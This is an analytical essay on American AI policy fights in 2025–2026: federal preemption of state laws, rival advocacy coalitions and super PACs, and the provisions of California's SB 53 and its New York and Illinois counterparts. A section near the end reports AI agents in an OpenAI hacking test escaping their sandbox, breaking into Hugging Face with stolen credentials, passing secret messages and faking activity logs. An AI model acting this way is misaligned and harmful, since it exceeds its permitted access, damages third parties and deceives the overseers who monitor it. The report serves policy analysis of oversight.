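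Some members of the coalition saw how Congress might divide them. A letter from whistleblower groups, published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), supported a federal law to protect employees who report dangers at AI companies. But the signers said they would not accept that law in exchange for letting Congress override state laws.

Republican leaders dropped the proposal in December. ARI credited state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. ARI had taken part in the campaign it was praising, so its explanation calls for some caution. Republicans who objected to the proposal may have mattered more than the letters.

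President Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's director, Alan Butler, as arguing that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

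Even if Butler is right about the law, an order that cannot repeal a law can still make it harder to keep. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the leading American attempt to prevent discrimination by automated decisions. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, since Colorado businesses had objected to the original Act for two years.

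Conservatives also continued to disagree with one another. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced a bill on frontier AI. The White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then won a seat in the state senate by defeating a sitting senator. Voters could have chosen him for many reasons, but opposing the White House on AI did not end his career.

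### The alliance for one national rulebook

Supporters of preemption also had a coalition. In January 2026 Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative group, led a letter asking Congress to work towards a national approach. Its signers included Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform, the Abundance Institute, and Alliance for the Future, which campaigns against restrictions on AI.

Three of the signers, Neil Chilson, Logan Kolas and Nathan Leamer, had also signed the June 2024 letter against SB 1047. Chilson and Kolas still worked for the same think tanks. Leamer had moved from the Digital First Project to run Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future. That political network gets much of its money from Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

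This is much stronger evidence of a coordinated campaign than anything connecting near-term harms scholars to industry, because it links accelerationist investors, a leading developer's president and free-market campaigners through a donor-funded organisation. It does not show that the donors wrote the letter or that the think tanks changed their views for money. Chilson had opposed SB 1047 more than a year before Leading the Future existed.

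Trade associations made the same demand on cost grounds. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so 94 per cent of the benefit depends on the association's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which only 131 became law, so most of the bills cost companies nothing beyond the expense of lobbying.

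In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA welcomed the proposal, but EPIC objected that it did little to protect people and a lot to promote dangerous systems. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that would treat state laws like Colorado's as invalid where they conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to override such laws.

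### Frontier rules in return for preemption

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered opponents of preemption federal safety rules in exchange for limits on state law. Large developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's safety requirements. States would have lost the power to regulate the *development* of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated how people use them.

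Some safety groups opposed this exchange, even though it would have given them national rules on catastrophic risk and left most state laws on hiring or policing in place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that ARI called the preemption a "generational mistake" and ran advertisements against it in Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's focus on catastrophe and loss of control but still opposed the exchange. He mentioned state laws on child safety and consumer protection, which are not his group's main concern.

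The bill would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In their reply to the 2023 pause letter, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had asked for documentation of training data. So even this narrower preemption threatened something each group wanted. In Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a coalition accepted that some of the bill's provisions were worthwhile but described the ban on state regulation as "the heart of this proposal".

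The Washington Examiner reported that industry groups also opposed the bill. This was a clear case of parallel opposition. A company that disliked the safety duties and a union that disliked the preemption could both want the bill to fail, but no single amendment would have satisfied them both.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan's office published an outline of a further revision, which would instead set federal minimum requirements that states could exceed.

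Suppose federal law gives the imaginary company Tern 72 hours to report a serious incident, and a state gives it only 24. If the federal law is a ceiling, Tern could ignore the state's deadline, but if it is a floor, Tern would have to report within 24 hours. A floor protects people in states with weak laws, but it does not give industry the single set of rules it wants.

The change came 16 days after elections in which Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). The timing fits two explanations. A year of letters and advertisements had probably made preemption harder for Trahan to defend, and the election meant that Democrats would soon have less need for Republican votes in the House.

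### Two rival political networks

Both sides of the preemption fight also spent money on the elections through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate their spending with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch figures in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

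Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

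Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs ARI, founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Carson therefore connects a campaign partly funded by Anthropic and its chief executive to the safety groups and unions that fought preemption. Yandle's model fits here, since Anthropic may gain from rules it already follows. But the unions had their own reasons to oppose preemption, and nothing on the public record suggests Anthropic paid for their letters.

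The largest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's total for the two networks is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. By either count, more than a quarter of all AI super PAC money went to this primary.

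Bores finished second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a prominent opponent without getting a clear supporter in his place. The defeat may still have shown other legislators that writing an AI law could hurt their chances of election.

| Contest | Leading the Future's side | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
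| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), partly from a pro-data-centre super PAC | None listed | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st, House | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th, House | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

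In Florida, the investors' network supported a Democrat while the safety network supported his Republican opponent. Each network has one group that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans, because both networks want allies in Congress whichever party controls it.

By November, association with AI had become a problem for candidates. Graham's opponent in South Carolina, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future started with about $100 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In October, even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was not working.

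Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, but it was a bad year for Republicans generally, so the results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Some reports also combine AI and cryptocurrency spending. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side those two industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. In a later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) showed that about $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto.

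The main reported donors to the two networks are technology investors, executives and companies. Scholars who study AI's present harms have no comparable fund. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which had signed the civil rights letter against preemption, told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". Both networks ran expensive campaigns, but neither had made opposition to data center construction its main cause.

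### How long the alliances last

The alliance between free-market groups and technology investors has been the steadiest. Some of the same people signed a 2024 letter against a state bill and, 19 months later in 2026, a letter for a national approach. The two groups can cooperate on almost any AI bill because both usually want fewer rules. A federal law that large companies could tolerate might divide them. OpenAI might accept compulsory safety tests in return for overriding state laws, while a libertarian think tank might object to those tests.

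Safety groups and unions have also worked together repeatedly. SEIU California and SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047 in 2024, and SAG-AFTRA joined the campaign against preemption a year later. Conservatives are less predictable partners. Hawley opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Steve Bannon signed the 2025 superintelligence statement, but Scalise and the White House led the attempts to override state laws.

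Scholars and campaigners concerned with present harms have sided with safety groups in every round of the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws since May 2025. In August 2024, Arnold and Toner hoped the two camps would unite around policies that both could support for their own reasons. The camps instead united to protect the states' power to pass laws, which was easier because they didn't have to decide whether a state should start with hiring software or frontier models.

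Such an alliance can end when the threat does, or when a legislator offers one member what it wants most. The whistleblower groups feared such an offer, and the Great American AI Act was an attempt to do this. All three major federal bills of December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place, so opposition to preemption no longer gives these groups a reason to take the same side. ARI and its allies have said that a federal law needs binding safety standards. A bill containing only those standards would offer little to a civil rights group that wants compulsory bias audits.

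## Which proposals survive all three sets of objections?

Here, a measure is *uncontested* if no scholars of present harms, accelerationists or companies have objected to it. It is *lightly contested* if critics want a later deadline or a smaller fine but could accept the measure itself. A measure can also be *enacted over opposition*, but this is much weaker evidence of agreement because the opponents may simply have lost a vote.

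By December 2026 no US state had passed a law that pauses AI development or requires developers to get a licence, so neither idea meets even the weakest standard. Compute thresholds have done better, with laws in California, New York and Illinois covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These laws use the threshold to decide who must disclose information, and none makes a developer wait for permission.

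### What California's experts recommended

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics what California should do instead. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had criticised the bill, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They circulated a draft in March 2025 and published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025) that June. The draft's reviewers, who did not necessarily endorse the final version, included Markus Anderljung, who had made the fullest case for licensing, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had supported SB 1047.

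The report takes an approach known as "trust but verify", in which companies design the precautions because they know most about their own models, but must publish them and let other people check. The report compares AI with tobacco, whose manufacturers concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. It suggests requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It also notes that a company could release a dangerous model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so legislators might protect employees who report a risk in good faith.

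*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a 2023 policy brief from Stanford, had already warned that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing could each fail if legislators did not match the rule to the problem. It favoured third-party audits and adverse event reporting, in which people tell the government when something has gone wrong. The brief was co-written by Cuéllar and Deborah Raji, among others. Representatives Lofgren and Eshoo had cited Raji's earlier work against SB 1047. At least one prominent scholar of present harms had therefore supported two of the measures that California was now considering.

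Both sides then used the California report in the fight over SB 53, Senator Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Three trade associations quoted its advice to be careful about disclosing "concrete vulnerabilities", and said the report advised against making companies send risk summaries to the state every three months. The advice doesn't support them very well, because it is about publishing details of specific weaknesses. Under the bill, the summaries would be confidential, and a company could propose another reasonable schedule.

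### SB 1047 and its three successors

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three states coordinated deliberately.

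The table compares these laws with the final text of SB 1047.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write, publish and follow one | Large developers write, publish and follow one | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
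| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious risks | None | Yes, with extra duties on internal reporting |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | None | None | None |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Yes | None | None | None |
| Dedicated regulator | A board within a state agency | None | A new office in the financial regulator | None |
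| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Public computing | Plan for CalCompute | Plan for CalCompute | None | None |

Safety frameworks and incident reports survive all three sets of objections. CSIS compared nine sets of rules, including the European Code of Practice and a proposal by Anthropic, and found four duties in all of them: write a framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. The nine are not independent evidence of wide agreement, because many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups, some with the same funders, worked on several of them.

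The later state laws leave out the duty on cloud companies to identify their customers, which EFF had opposed on privacy grounds. They put duties only on model developers and, in Illinois, on auditors.

New York's legislators originally passed a much tougher version of the RAISE Act, which allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also protected whistleblowers, and an early draft required outside audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says negotiators "quietly stripped" the audits after months of heavy industry influence.

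### What SB 53 gave up

In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added audits to SB 53. They would have started in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined the bill again and listed what legislators had since changed to satisfy opponents. A comparison of the texts gives this picture:

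| Subject | Before the late amendments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for dealing with serious risks |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights | Reportable | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
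| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to money or property rights | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last of these changes made the bill stricter. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's account is consistent with that, but does not identify which organisation asked for each change.

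Removing the audits went against the advice of Newsom's own experts, who had emphasised independent evaluation. Companies often hire outside contractors to attack a model and find its weaknesses, but the final text of SB 53 removed protection for contractors who report something alarming.

The fines are harder to compare. SB 53's maximum is far below the $21 million that the imaginary company Tern could have faced for a first violation of SB 1047. But SB 1047 required harm or an imminent threat, while California can fine a large developer under SB 53 just for failing to publish a document. Tern's revenue is too low for it to be fined under SB 53 in this way.

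### Wider support and smaller objections

The committee's September list has 56 entries in support of SB 53, including three for Encode under different branches or names. Five organisations opposed the bill and another four opposed it unless amended. In June 2024, SB 1047 had 21 opponents across both categories. The committee warned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments, so these counts only approximate opinion on the final text.

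The new supporters are more informative than the totals. Anthropic, which had stopped short of formally supporting SB 1047, supported SB 53, as did the California Federation of Labor Unions, a council of iron workers and Common Sense Media. Oakland Privacy, which had asked for changes to SB 1047, gave SB 53 its full support. TechEquity Action, the advocacy arm of a group that had been absent from the 2024 list, also supported the bill.

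The University of California also supported SB 53, although researchers and students there had criticised its predecessor. The university stood to gain, because the bill asks the state to set up CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, on a UC campus if possible.

EFF, the AI Now Institute and DAIR are not on the list. They may have had no objection, or they may have thought the bill was about the wrong harms. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so it would not cover a hiring tool that unfairly rejected a million people.

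Free-market writers were warmer towards California's SB 53 than towards most AI regulation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports disclosure instead of approval before release, but has doubts about how the law defines a frontier model. Neither think tank represents accelerationist investors, and the Trump administration still opposes state AI laws that it considers burdensome. SB 53 partly addresses that objection by letting California's emergency office accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict.

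The trade associations still objected to the bill. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records representatives of CalChamber, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress speaking against it at the September hearing. When Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked Wiener why the large technology platforms had taken no position, he replied that he could not speak for them. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

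In their letter, three of the associations called a $1 million penalty excessive for a "possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to fix a mistake before the state could punish it. They also thought 15 days might be too short to establish the facts of an incident. These objections concern the law's terms and don't rule out some version of it.

The associations objected more broadly to the whistleblower rules. They argued that California already protected employees who reported lawbreaking or unsafe working conditions, and that SB 53 should not create a special rule for one industry. They also thought people would disagree about what counted as a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. Some House Democrats had praised similar protections in SB 1047, even though they opposed that bill.

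The California report had already identified the weakness in industry's argument that SB 53's whistleblower protection is unnecessary: a dangerous decision may be legal. Suppose Tern's managers ignore a test showing that their model could help someone build a weapon. If they lie to the public about it, they break SB 53, and the state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports the lie. If they say nothing, they may have broken no law. SB 53 could still protect a member of the safety team who reported the danger, but probably not an engineer from another team who saw the test results. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises SB 53 for narrowing eligibility in this way.

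CalCompute is the only measure that is nearly uncontested. EFF and the Chamber of Progress both praised it in 2024, and the associations' objections to SB 53 that the committee reproduced are all about other parts of the bill. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, told the hearing that CalCompute had "nearly universal support". She said Stanford had about 300 of the specialised chips needed to develop large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million.

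But CalCompute is also the proposal furthest from being put into practice. Under SB 53, a 14-member consortium, with three seats for unions and three for public interest groups, would plan the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but only if legislators fund the work. Some critics might object once the state has to decide how much to spend and who can use the chips.

Safety frameworks and incident reports are lightly contested, since the remaining complaints mostly concern deadlines, fines and which developers the law covers. Whistleblower protection also has wide support, but SB 53's version became law over industry opposition, as did Illinois's audit requirement. None of the three laws kept the duty to be able to shut down a model or the customer checks by computing cluster operators, both listed in the table.

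### The attack that nobody had to report

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 was the first serious test of SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. Their only route to the internet was supposed to be an internal service that downloads software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with full internet access. They then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to get into Hugging Face's systems, taking more than 17,000 automated actions in a few hours.

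SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and the harm to Hugging Face fell far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

Under the bill's July 2025 text, the state could have argued that a break-in had to be reported, because the bill then covered a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". A lawyer could have disputed whether a break-in damages those rights. Legislators had removed the words by September.

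Another clause that might have applied requires developers to report a model that deceives them to evade their monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to Mission Local, an independent investigation found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The clause makes an exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior", which KQED takes to cover OpenAI's experiment. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, and it is not obvious that it was also a test of deception. It is harder to say whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, a condition legislators had also added after July.

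Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. His claim is reasonable, because the bill would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a disaster. Nathan Calvin, now at Encode, thinks the bill's audits might also have helped prevent such incidents. That is much more speculative, because an auditor who visited once a year could easily have missed a flaw that OpenAI's own staff did not know about.

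Two of the House Democrats who had asked for the veto, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret it. Khanna still wanted federal regulation, including rules on the training method he blamed for the attack.

### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

Nobody outside government can count the incident reports that companies have filed. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and the emergency office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due on the same day.

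Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She was not accusing a particular company of breaking the law. But if the chair of the committee that examined the bill cannot tell whether companies obey it, ordinary readers of their safety documents probably cannot either.

In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the possible violation was especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The group argued that if OpenAI found its obligations unclear, it should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but did not confirm an investigation. Attorney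 General Rob Bonta did announce an investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The case is difficult partly because each company writes the framework it must then obey. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), published just before SB 53 took effect, noted that what counts as a violation of a company's framework "remains legally unclear". Precise promises are easier to enforce than vague ones, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones.

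Small fines add to the problem. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses another Californian law, AB 2013, which makes developers describe their training data. A violation can cost up to $2,500, while an honest description might help someone sue for copyright infringement, so a developer may rationally choose to break the law. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 400 times larger but only 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Admitting to a serious danger could easily cost such a company more in lost sales.

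### Does disclosure survive because it changes so little?

There is good evidence for this explanation. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed while more modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" had become law. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and many of its competitors already followed. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California still sets no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

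SB 53 lets a large developer weaken its own safety framework, but the developer must publish any significant change within 30 days and explain the reason. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers.

Anthropic replies that voluntary practices can disappear under competition. If one developer saves a month by skipping its safety report, others have a reason to skip theirs. A law requiring every developer to publish a report removes some of that pressure, even if none of them has to do anything new at first.

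Other defenders see disclosure as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act too early may choose useless rules, while those who wait may leave people unprotected. It presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for better laws later, but acknowledges that California still needs better ways to test companies' claims and more information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the result, including Cuéllar, now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, now at OpenAI.

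The first year gives this argument mixed support. Evidence from 2026 did lead to demands for stronger rules, but the most important evidence did not come through SB 53. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and OpenAI later chose to explain its part in it. OpenAI also let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate on terms it set. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

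A state with power to demand records could have asked about May. The confidential summaries sent to the emergency office may contain useful warnings that have already influenced officials. If so, the 2027 report may give the public some idea of them, but it will not name companies and must leave out anything that would compromise their trade secrets or security.

### Audits and shutdown powers return

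Illinois revived the audits that California and New York had dropped. From January 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Dunne expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, so Californians may benefit from the Illinois audits. Dougherty (2026) reports that legislators estimate the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market.

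OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, while other technology companies lobbied hard against it. OpenAI could not have been responding to the public outcry over Hugging Face, because Pritzker signed the bill ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The two companies may have thought audits would make their safety claims more credible. They may also have preferred one predictable template to a different law in every state, and they can afford auditors more easily than smaller rivals.

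The audits also check only whether a company has followed its own safety framework. If Tern grew large enough to be audited but promised very little, it could pass every year. Because the company hires the auditor, Dave Karpf's objection to evaluators who depend on the firms they inspect applies here too.

California has begun to reconsider as well. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state certify independent organisations to review AI models. Moses explains that these reviews are voluntary. If someone sues a developer over harm, a court can consider a review, but passing one does not settle whether the developer is liable. Another new law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but it does not require developers to hire them.

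OpenAI had asked for more than this. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August, two years after opposing SB 1047, the company said California should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards".

Newsom then returned to a measure in the bill he had vetoed. In California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI and agents that had defeated companies' security, and told officials to consider compulsory independent verification, auditors inside AI companies, wider incident reporting and an emergency shutdown, or "kill switch". His advisers included Alondra Nelson, who had led work on a proposed AI bill of rights in the Biden White House, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). Her involvement shows that someone known for work on civil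 rights was willing to advise on catastrophic risk, but not that scholars of present harms generally support a shutdown duty.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents them as next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the governor promoted the shutdown idea in particular. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any resulting bill. Moses notes that Californian laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators agree to an earlier date.

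A CSIS analysis that covered events only up to June 2026 had concluded that the kill switch "lost traction" after SB 1047. The kill switch's return suggests that opposition to a measure can weaken quickly after an accident. Open-weight developers would still have reason to object if a new law extended the shutdown requirement to copies outside their control, as early versions of SB 1047 did.

A shutdown duty also works only if someone notices the problem. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion several days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, so a shutdown switch at OpenAI would have ended that attack only if the company had been watching its agents more closely.
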